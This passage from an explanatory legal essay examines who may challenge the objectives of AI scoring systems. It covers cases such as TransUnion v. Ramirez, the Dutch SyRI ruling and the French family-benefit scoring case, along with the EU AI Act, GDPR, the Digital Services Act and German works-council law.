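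The Supreme Court applied these tests to an automated matching product in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders an alert for customers whose names might be on the US Treasury's list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with a misleading alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages for the careless matching. The majority compared the alerts in the other 6,332 files, which no outsider had read, to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

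The faulty design was the same for all 8,185 people. The majority did accept that someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm may ask for an order to prevent it. People who want to change an objective usually want such an order more than money, but they must show that they face the risk themselves. In a 1983 case about police chokeholds in Los Angeles, the Court ruled that a man whom officers had choked could not seek a ban on the practice, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A court could likewise turn away a benefits claimant whom the agency has wrongly checked once, if the claimant cannot show that it is likely to happen again.

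Organisations have found it harder to establish standing since *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations had sued the Food and Drug Administration for loosening its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they did not prescribe. The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent money on research and public information to counter the decision. The justices unanimously held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. They distinguished the case from one in 1982, in which a landlord's lies about vacant flats had directly hampered a housing charity's counselling service. By that reasoning, a welfare-rights charity might be able to sue if an agency gave its advisers false information, but not merely because it had paid for a study of the agency's algorithm.

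An American association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone and the case fits the association's purpose. This rule helps unions and claimants' groups. It does little for research institutes and digital-rights organisations that have no members among the people an AI system scores, even though they are often the first to work out what the system is predicting.

The Court acknowledged that its approach may leave nobody able to challenge some policies, and said that people can take such grievances to the political branches instead. This is the elected minister's argument again, and it still doesn't address cases where a vendor chose the proxy and no politician voted on it. The federal tests do not bind state courts, some of which let more people sue. California, for instance, lets taxpayers sue over illegal public spending without showing special injury.

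### Individual concern in the EU courts

The European Union's courts in Luxembourg hear challenges to the acts of EU institutions and agencies. A person challenging an act that is not addressed to them must usually show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase strictly in *Plaumann* (1963), when a German importer of clementines contested a decision about customs duty. He had to show that the decision affected him because of attributes peculiar to him or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else. His challenge failed because anyone could import clementines. A 2009 treaty change removed the individual concern requirement for some rules that take effect without further measures, but left the *Plaumann* test in place for legislation.

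The test is harder to pass when the harm affects more people. In *Carvalho*, which ended in 2021, families from several countries and a Sami youth association argued that the EU's targets for cutting greenhouse gases were too weak. The judges replied that climate change affects everyone in one way or another, so it did not concern the claimants individually. If EU legislation required a risk score for every visitor who enters without a visa, a visitor who objected to what the score measured could expect a similar answer.

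Environmental groups can challenge some acts of EU institutions in court without proving individual concern. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, participation and justice, requires its parties to give such groups access to review procedures. Under the EU regulation that implements it, a non-profit group can ask an EU institution to reconsider an administrative act that the group believes breaks environmental law. The group's main aim must be environmental protection, and it must have pursued that aim for more than two years. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the group can go to court. A 2021 amendment opened the procedure to members of the public too, for example when at least 4,000 people from five member states support a request. The regulation applies to an AI system only where environmental law covers that system.

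In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights let an association of older Swiss women sue Switzerland over its climate policy. It turned away four individual members because their own exposure to heatwaves was not severe enough to make them victims under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges tied the association's standing to the special features of climate change, so an association with a complaint about AI cannot count on the same treatment. Still, the case shows that a court can let a group sue over a widely shared harm without letting everyone affected sue.

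Most public bodies that deploy AI in Europe are national or local, so disputes about them begin in national courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. National rules on standing vary. German administrative courts generally require claimants to assert a violation of their own rights, except in fields where a statute allows associations to sue. Dutch and French courts are more willing to hear an organisation whose founding documents commit it to the interests at stake, and both countries have had large cases against systems that score the public.

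### SyRI: a lawful aim and an unlawful system

The Dutch government built System Risk Indication (SyRI) to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A group of public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a neighbourhood. An intermediary combined their records under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and education. When a record matched the model, the intermediary restored the name and passed the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people to report as worth investigating. The government kept the model secret and had no duty to tell people it had reported them.

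Five organisations sued the state in 2018: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups, a foundation of independent psychotherapists and the national council that represents benefit claimants. The largest trade union federation, FNV, joined them, as did the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting them.

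The organisations relied on a provision of the Dutch Civil Code that lets a foundation or association sue to protect similar interests of other people, if its own articles commit it to those interests. This mattered a great deal in practice. Someone whom SyRI had reported might never learn of it, and a resident whose data had passed through without a match had suffered nothing that an American court would call concrete. The organisations could attack the legislation itself without finding anyone whom SyRI had wronged. (In 2020 the Netherlands tightened its requirements on how such organisations govern and fund themselves.)

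On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to private life, because Dutch judges may test an act of parliament against treaties but not against the constitution. A state may interfere with that right for a legitimate aim if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted the aim as legitimate, agreeing that fraud damages the social security system, that the government has good reason to fight it, and that it may use new technology to do so.

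The court rejected the means the state had used to catch fraud, finding that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and respect for private life. The main reason was that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. Residents could not find out which facts had counted against them, and the judges could not test the model to see whether the state had dealt with the risk of bias. That risk worried them because the state had run SyRI only in "problem" districts. No independent body examined a project before it started. The court therefore held that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system.

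Critics objected to SyRI's secrecy, but they also thought it wrong to treat everyone in a poor district as a possible fraudster. That second objection concerns what the state was looking for and where, and the ruling addresses it only through the risk of discrimination. A government that published its model, informed residents and arranged independent checks could use a new system on the same people for the same purpose and have a fair chance of defending it. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law, which opponents named "Super SyRI", that lets groups of public bodies pool and analyse personal data, with more safeguards than SyRI had.

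### The French case against family-benefit scores

France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has scored recipients since the 2010s to decide whose files its local offices should check. Every month it analyses the data of more than 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights association that leads a coalition against the system. The case is the closest real counterpart to the invented benefits agency.

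The application that opened the case, La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance*, describes how CNAF built the version in use from 2020. Each year, inspectors check the files of 10,500 recipients chosen at random. CNAF defined the target group as those whose files revealed an overpayment of at least €600 over six months, tested 4,360 variables, and kept the 41 that best identified that group. The resulting formula gives every recipient a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of belonging to it. La Quadrature du Net stresses that the target is overpayment, whether or not the recipient meant to deceive. CNAF has said that a check can also uncover money owed to the recipient, and CNAF (2026) explains that inspectors review the whole file rather than a single benefit. But in the version that the coalition challenged, the target group contained only people who had been overpaid,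 so any arrears that inspectors found were a by-product.

The coalition could not challenge a decree creating the scores, because none had been published. In July 2024, 15 organisations instead wrote to CNAF's director demanding that he repeal the decision to use the system. He did not reply, and after two months French law treated his silence as a refusal. On 15 October 2024 they asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that refusal. This procedure helps people contest an objective because it turns a continuing practice into a decision that a judge can review, and the claimants do not need a recipient with a bad score.

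The organisations need an *intérêt à agir*, a sufficient interest in bringing the case, and in their application they argue this for each organisation separately, based on its statutes. APF France handicap includes fighting discrimination against disabled people among its stated aims. AADJAM, which helps young people leaving state care, can go to court to defend individual or collective interests. The association of social workers relies on its aim of promoting the profession for the good of the people it serves. Several also list earlier cases in which the Conseil d'État heard them. The groups speak for many of the people who would find it hardest to sue alone, and CNAF processes the data of 13.5 million children.

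The coalition bases its case on data protection and equality law. It argues that the scoring uses far more personal data than its purpose justifies, that the score is itself a kind of automated decision that EU law restricts, that the system discriminates against protected groups, and that it has no proper legal basis. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, supported the discrimination claim in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025.

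CNAF replies that an official, not the score, decides whether to open a check, and that it needs the disputed variables anyway to calculate benefits. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of early 2026, answers for the coalition that using family circumstances to calculate benefits harms nobody, but using them to raise a suspicion score means less favourable treatment. It also cites the minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee, which record that inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 per cent of scores. This suggests that officials exercise little discretion over the highest-scoring files.

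CNAF and the coalition disagree most sharply about poverty. According to the brief, CNAF told the court that its targeting tends "par construction" (by design) to select low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects households with no income less. It added that choosing files at random, or by the largest sums, would just put the pressure on other people. The coalition answers that this design is exactly what it calls discrimination. CNAF is right that every way of choosing files burdens somebody. But its defence also suggests that dropping a few variables would not correct the imbalance. Benefits that depend on income and family circumstances are probably easier to overpay, so any accurate predictor of overpayment will tend to select the people who receive them, unless CNAF targets something other than overpayment.

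Minutes of its ethics committee from November 2025 record a high risk of litigation over targeting models across Europe (CNAF, 2025). The minutes also record that the Council of Europe has called since 2017 for public bodies to abandon such models, which would mean choosing files at random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

In January 2026 ten more organisations joined the case, among them two trade union confederations and AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. Although the coalition announced them as new plaintiffs, the court papers list them as interveners, who support the original claim but cannot continue the case if it fails. On 15 January CNAF published the source code of a new model that it had begun using that month. It did not publish the code of the version that the coalition had challenged, which La Quadrature du Net formally requested from CNAF on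 28 January.

A deployer can retrain a model in less time than a court takes to judge it, so a challenge to one version may be out of date before the ruling. French law partly addresses this problem. The coalition has asked the judges, if they find the original refusal lawful, to consider whether the new model has since made the scoring unlawful and, if so, to repeal it themselves. The coalition relies on a CNAF study in which recipients of several benefits, including the minimum income, were over-represented among the highest 5 per cent of scores under both versions, though CNAF disputes the study's reliability.

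The coalition expected the Conseil d'État to hear the case (no. 498440) in spring 2026. No ruling had been found by early December 2026, so the court has not publicly decided whether the scoring is lawful, or on what ground.

The Conseil d'État's other recent decisions suggest that standing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In June 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) confirmed that a union could challenge the extension of a collective agreement it had signed, because of the collective interests it defends. A month earlier, in a case brought by associations, the court had ruled on what judges should do when the administration refuses to repair a malfunctioning service, using the state's online system for foreigners as its example. The harder limit is the court's unwillingness to redefine public policy. In 2021 Amnesty International France and other groups asked it to end discriminatory identity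 checks by the police. In October 2023 the judges accepted that such checks were not isolated incidents but refused to issue an order, because that would have meant redefining public policy. In October 2025 the Conseil d'État (2025) ruled on similar demands from associations over the state's refusal to act on shortages of doctors and on tobacco sales to minors. A request to abolish one scoring system fits more easily within a judge's role than a request to reform policing, but a request that CNAF search as hard for arrears as for overpayments might not.

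### Idaho and Houston: winning on procedure

American claimants have won cases over automated systems when they could identify something the state was taking from them. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care in the community through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2011 many of them saw their budgets fall sharply. When they asked why, the state said that the formula was a trade secret. Some sued, and their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew into a class action for about 4,000 people. They met the federal tests for standing because each claimant could name a sum of money, the formula that had reduced it and an order that would restore it.

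The litigation forced the state to disclose the formula, which estimated what each person's care should cost from an assessment of their condition and from past spending. The state had built it on poor data, after discarding a large share of its records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional rule that government can't take people's property, including benefits they are legally entitled to, without fair procedures. He also found the state's notices didn't explain the cuts well enough for people to contest them.

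In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets, with input from the people who depend on them. That gave participants more influence than a simple correction would have, but the formula's purpose stayed the same. The judge did not object to the state using statistics to divide a limited sum, or say that past spending was the wrong guide to what a disabled person needs, although relying on past spending caused errors in the hospital algorithm too.

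The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued their school district in 2014 over the way it measured teachers' performance. The district used software from SAS, a private company, that compared pupils' progress in standardised tests with the progress it predicted, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. They argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, and that nobody could check them because SAS kept its code and calculations secret.

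In 2017, the federal court rejected the teachers' challenge to the measure but let their challenge to its secrecy go to trial. The judge applied a test under which government may act on any rational belief that a policy serves a legitimate goal, and even a crude measure of teaching can pass that test. The secrecy claim survived because a teacher facing dismissal had no meaningful way to find out whether her score was right. Even the district could not reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score also depended on other teachers' data, so an error in one could affect others.

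The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be independently verified. Nobody disputed the stated aim of better teaching. The objection that prevailed was only to the formula's secrecy, so a district could have satisfied it by publishing the formula while still using test results as a proxy for good teaching.

The case against SyRI in The Hague followed the same pattern. To condemn a purpose or a proxy, a judge has to say what the government should aim for, so judges usually prefer to rule on secrecy, bad data or missing safeguards, and one of these grounds is often available. Such rulings can bring large practical gains, since Idaho had to start again and the Dutch government gave up SyRI. But claimants who need a different objective get one only if the deployer decides to reconsider the purpose while repairing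 the procedure.

### Whose harm falls outside the tests

Harm that is certain to happen to somebody, but not to anyone in particular, is hard to sue over in US federal courts. The invented agency has 9,500 claimants who have not been overpaid, and at least 500 of them will face a needless check, an average risk of 5.3 per cent each. Before the system launches, a claimants' association with 100 such members can be more than 99 per cent sure that inspectors will call on at least one of them. But the Supreme Court rejected an argument of this form in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Environmental groups had contested rules on small timber sales in national forests, and the four dissenting justices thought it obvious that some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members would visit an affected forest. The majority insisted that the groups name a member who would be harmed. The association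 would therefore have to wait until the system was running, when changing the objective costs far more. The Dutch rule has no such requirement, and The Hague court could examine what SyRI might do to residents in general.

People whom a system deters from applying have a related problem of proof. James Adams, a Delaware lawyer, challenged rules that reserved judgeships for members of the two main political parties. The Supreme Court held in *Carney v. Adams* (2020) that he lacked standing because he had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply. A carer who has given up on an employer would need similar evidence, such as earlier applications or a message asking about a vacancy. Rejected applicants have less to prove, at least against a public employer. In a 1993 dispute over city contracts reserved for minority-owned firms, the Court accepted that being unable to compete on equal terms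 is an injury in itself, so the claimants did not have to prove they would have won a contract.

When an AI system does a small harm to a great many people, it can be hard for any of them to sue. In the EU courts, the number of people affected counts against each person's claim to standing. An American court might accept a loss of a few dollars, but someone has to find the case worth bringing, and a vague worsening of public life is not a concrete injury. If a city's software sent repair crews wherever residents complained most, neighbourhoods that complained less would gradually get worse roads. A resident could sue over a broken axle, but would find it hard to show that the city's decision to go by complaints had caused it.

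Representative organisations can fill much of this gap because they do not have to wait for an injured person to come forward. But someone must have founded them, and their standing depends on what the founders wrote into their statutes. France already had associations for disabled people, tenants, unemployed people and social workers when CNAF's scores became controversial. Applicants rejected by a hiring screen have nothing in common except the rejection, and few know about each other. Well-funded interests can form an association whenever they need one.

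Recipients who are owed money but whom the system passes over remain the hardest case, even under the generous European rules on standing. An association for poor households could plausibly get a hearing in Paris on their behalf, but it would still have to show that CNAF breaks a law by not looking for them. It might be able to rely on equality law if the underpaid belonged disproportionately to a protected group. If they were spread evenly through the population, the association would have standing but very little legal basis for a claim.

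## What do AI and labour laws let affected people challenge?

A court may reject a challenge to an AI system's objective because the person bringing it lacks standing, or because no law forbids the objective. Legislators can remove both obstacles by specifying who may bring a challenge and on what grounds. The European Union has done this more than most jurisdictions, through its data protection law of 2016, its Digital Services Act of 2022, and the AI Act and Platform Work Directive of 2024, though older labour laws in some countries go further.

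The table puts the same four questions to each law.

| Law | Who may act | Can they reach the objective? | When | What must the deployer do in reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: impact assessment | No outsider has a right to take part | Only if the deployer chooses to raise it | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 for new systems | Nothing; it reports to a regulator |
| EU AI Act: complaint | Anyone | Only if the objective breaks the act | Since 2 August 2026 | Answer the regulator, if it investigates |
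| EU AI Act: explanation | A person subject to a significant decision | No | After the decision | Explain the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR: automated decisions | The person concerned | No | After the decision | Provide human review |
| GDPR: impact assessment | People whose data is used, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | They can comment on it | Before processing starts | Consider their views |
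| GDPR: complaint | The person concerned, or a non-profit | Yes, if the purpose is unlawful | At any time | Answer the regulator, which must inform the complainant |
| Digital Services Act | Users may complain; regulators enforce | Yes, where a very large platform's objective creates a serious social risk | Yearly assessments, and on complaint | Reduce the risk |
| US federal guidance | End users and the public, where appropriate | They can comment on it | During design and use | Take feedback into account |
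| Colorado | A person who receives an adverse decision | No | From 1 January 2027 | Explain, correct data and offer human review |
| South Korea | An "affected person" | They can ask for the main criteria | Since 22 January 2026 | Explain, as far as feasible |
| German works council law | The works council | Often, if the system can monitor staff or sets performance pay | Before introduction | Reach agreement or accept a binding ruling |
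| Spanish Workers' Statute | Workers' representatives | They can learn it but not block it | While the system is in use | Disclose parameters and rules |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | In part | Before major changes, every two years and after a decision | Consult, review decisions and sometimes change the system |

### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

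The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. Before first using such a system, some deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so an ordinary employer that buys software to screen job applicants is exempt.

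The deployer must describe how it will use the system in line with its "intended purpose", for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It does not have to justify the purpose or compare the system with one that predicts something else. The hypothetical benefits agency would have to list the honest claimants whom inspectors might trouble. It could plausibly leave out the underpaid by arguing that using the system changes nothing for them. The requirement therefore repeats the circularity that Goodin found in the all-affected principle.

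The deployer also does not have to consult anyone. The European Commission's *Recital 96* reproduces an explanatory passage saying that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the governments did not accept this in the negotiations.

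Human rights bodies have pressed for the stakeholder engagement that Parliament failed to secure in law. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called it essential to these assessments and urged the Commission to consult on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer confederation, argues that a meaningful assessment must involve deliberation with affected groups and a record of what participants discussed and decided. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether a deployer considered an objection to its proxy or never heard one. *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) that drew on interviews with companies and public bodies, found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas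 do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, which suggests that many would not think of such an objection themselves.

The deployer sends the completed questionnaire to its *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the act. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in a mostly public EU database. Campaigners can use these summaries, though a summary of risks may omit the quantity the system predicts.

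In July 2026 the EU amended the act before most of these duties had begun. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date for the high-risk systems discussed here from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, objects that this exemption rewards companies for getting systems onto the market before the deadline. The exemption also discourages companies from fixing a bad objective afterwards, since a significant redesign would bring the system within the act.

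The amendments kept the impact assessment, which some in industry had wanted to remove, but let deployers reuse parts of the assessment they already make under data protection law. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplicated work, but fears that deployers will treat the older document as sufficient. That fear is reasonable because a data protection assessment covers what an organisation does with personal data, and an agency can handle the data properly while pursuing the wrong objective.

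### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

The act's rules on standing are broad. Under Article 85, any person, company or association with grounds to think that somebody has broken the act may complain to a market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, notes that complainants do not have to show a specific interest. The carer who gave up applying for jobs, whom an American federal court would probably turn away, could therefore complain on the same terms as a rejected applicant. So could a research institute with no members.

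The regulator must take complaints "into account" in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but the act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Standing requires a duty to answer as well as a right to complain, so the act provides only part of it. National administrative law may impose that duty in some countries.

A complaint must also allege a breach of the act, and the few rules in it that concern objectives are its outright bans. Nobody may use AI in the EU to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, or to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties. A complaint about one of these systems challenges its purpose, so the deployer cannot answer by adding safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the act has also banned certain systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.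 But predicting overpayments, or which applicants will stay for two years, is lawful, and the act has no general rule that a proxy must serve the stated purpose. A complainant could try to rely on the act's requirements on data quality and bias, once these apply.

The complaints procedure formally opened on 2 August 2026, but it may be hard to find the right office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the July amendments, lists only five countries that had notified the Commission of their point of contact without reservation: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Three more notifications awaited final national decisions.

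The amendments also make some systems harder to find. A provider may decide that its product is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area. It must still register the product, but EDRi points out that the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for that decision or the countries where the product is on sale. Equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights could be useful allies for affected people because they can obtain documents that the public cannot see, though they now have to get these documents through the market surveillance authority.

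Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must equip people to challenge the decision. A good explanation might reveal the proxy by accident. If an employer tells a carer that its hiring screen scored her badly because people with gaps in their employment tend to leave early, she learns that the employer is selecting for length of stay. But the article gives her no right to argue that the employer should select for something else.

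The Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, because the amendments did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It usually lets the person contest such a decision, demand human intervention and give their point of view. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened these rights by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling helps people when the officials judging them rarely question the score.

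Two lesser-known provisions deal more directly with a system's objective. An organisation planning risky data processing must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the purposes of the processing and assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate to them. The organisation must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. In 2017 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation should record its reasons if it goes ahead against those views, or if it decides not to seek any. This is closer to a duty to reply than anything in the AI Act's version of the assessment, but it is only guidance, and the organisation doesn't have to publish the record.

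The purposes of data processing must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and a regulator can prohibit processing whose purposes aren't. A person who complains to a data protection authority must be told about progress or the outcome within three months, and can go to court if the authority doesn't respond or they dispute its answer. A non-profit that works on data protection can complain and go to court on a person's behalf. Each country may also let such groups act without anyone's authorisation, which helps when people don't know that a system is targeting them. A regulator would still probably treat finding overpayments as a legitimate purpose and focus on the data used to do it.

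These rights may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wide revision of EU data law, and on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"), reports that the Council's position would make it easier to train AI on personal data but keep a right to object. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the three institutions must then negotiate.

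The proposal matters to people who want to contest objectives partly because it would limit requests for one's own data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and drivers who pool their data can sometimes work out what an app rewards. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that it considers abusive, including some made for purposes other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European trade unions' research institute, which concludes that the proposal as a whole would weaken employees' data rights.

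### Recommender systems and the Digital Services Act

A *recommender system* decides which posts, videos or products a person sees first. Its objective is usually a prediction of what will keep people watching, clicking or buying. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. A user who dislikes the objective can switch to that version, but everyone else's feed stays the same, so switching does not help someone who worries about the feed's effect on other people's children or on an election.

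The act addresses that worry through regulators. Every year, the largest platforms must assess whether their services create *systemic risks* to, for example, fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of minors. They must consider how their recommenders contribute, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. The act lists adapting the recommender as one remedy. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing its highly personalised recommender and features such as infinite scrolling. It suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission was objecting to what the product is built to do, which regulators and judges in the cases described earlier mostly avoided doing.

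Affected people have a modest part in this. Users, and organisations they authorise, can complain to a national coordinator, and both sides have a right to be heard in the proceedings. The act's preamble encourages but does not require platforms to involve affected groups in their risk assessments. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also made the platform's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A chatbot built into a very large search engine would therefore have to undergo a test of its social effects that no hiring screen has to undergo.

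### Feedback and appeals in the United States

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports on a January 2024 workshop where officials, technologists and lawyers discussed how to preserve due process when American agencies use AI. One recommendation would let people challenge the proxy a system uses, at least within their own case. If the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", applicants should be able to present evidence relevant to that test even if the software ignores it. The participants also wanted agencies to notify the public before deciding to adopt AI and to consult people while developing it.

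Federal policy moved partway towards giving affected people a say in government AI, then partly retreated. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its intended purpose and expected benefits, test it and plan for monitoring. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate.

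M-25-21 tells agencies to consult end users and the public where appropriate, and to consider their feedback. It no longer specifically mentions affected communities. "End users" may well be the agency's own staff, who could mainly want a system that saves them time. An agency that consulted only its inspectors about a fraud detector could learn a lot about the screen layout without learning anything about people who are underpaid. The memorandum gives the public no right to sue if an agency ignores it, and agencies can grant waivers.

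Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law once, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that uses automated technology to help decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance must tell people so. Someone who receives an adverse decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law no longer requires impact assessments, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Human review did little to correct the hospital algorithm, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a bad objective in Colorado.

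### South Korea's affected persons

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. The act distinguishes them from "users", who receive the product or service, so a patient assessed by a hospital's software has their own status even though the hospital is the customer.

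That status entitles an affected person to a meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind the system's output, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The phrase "criteria and principles" is closer to the system's objective than the EU's "main elements" of a decision, and the Korean definition does not mention a decision at all. An underpaid claimant might argue that an agency's choice of what to look for significantly affects a fundamental right, although a Korean authority could well disagree. The act gives her no right to demand a different criterion. Operators of high-impact AI are expected only to try to assess its effect on fundamental rights, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

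### Individuals, groups and the missing middle

Most of these rights belong to individuals who have already received a decision, although the specialists interviewed by Schmude and colleagues thought collective challenges were more promising but underdeveloped in the EU. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and asked each of them to sort 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest AI into groups of their own choosing. Participants usually put the cards on explanation in one pile but spread the cards on contesting across piles with names such as control, appeals, audits and judicial remedies. Some had not come across the term "contestability" before. It is less surprising that laws treat contesting differently when people who work on AI regulation have such different ideas of what it means.

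One participant doubted that people could use their rights at all without help. Another predicted that institutions that handled challenges properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". An organisation that brings one well-prepared challenge on behalf of a thousand people would address both concerns, because those people would not have to prepare their own challenges and the institution would have only one to handle. Schmude and colleagues recommend giving the public a say earlier, and more over a system's values and policies than its technical details. They suggest citizens' assemblies or advocacy groups for people who cannot take part fully, such as children.

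From 27 July 2026, the EU's law on representative actions covers breaches of the AI Act. A consumer organisation approved by a member state can ask a court to stop a breach that harms consumers generally, without naming a victim or proving a loss. This avoids the problem of unidentified victims that defeated the environmental groups in *Summers*. However, the law protects people as customers of a business, so it will mostly exclude benefit claimants and job applicants. The organisation must also still show that the AI system's objective breaks a rule.

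### Why workers often have the strongest position

Employees have a representative body before a dispute begins, which borrowers, patients and claimants usually lack. In many countries the law requires employers to deal with that body. Employers also have practical reasons to do so, because they need their staff to use the system and staff can strike. By contrast, a bank can introduce a new credit score without the cooperation of the applicants it will reject.

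German law is the clearest example of this position. Employees in any private business with at least five permanent staff of voting age can elect a *works council*, though fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of *co-determination* over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have read this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, which covers much modern software. The employer may not introduce the system until the two sides agree. If they cannot agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee, whose ruling replaces the agreement. The committee has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. If an employer introduces the system without an agreement or ruling, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

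Suppose a call centre wants software that ranks its agents by calls completed per hour. The works council can object that this measure penalises agents who take time over difficult customers, and can hold out for a different measure, for rankings by team, or for no ranking. It can do this without showing that the employer has broken a law, and before anyone loses a bonus. Where the software sets performance pay, the council generally has a separate right of co-determination over the rates and the method, unless a collective agreement already fixes them. Since 2021 it has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI, which partly answers Huang and Grote's doubt that ordinary people can judge a model's reliability.

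Co-determination exists to protect employees from surveillance and unfair pay, so a works council cannot use it to decide which customers a bank should lend to. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. Job applicants don't vote for the council, but it can help them indirectly because guidelines for selecting new staff need its consent, including guidelines that an AI system draws up.

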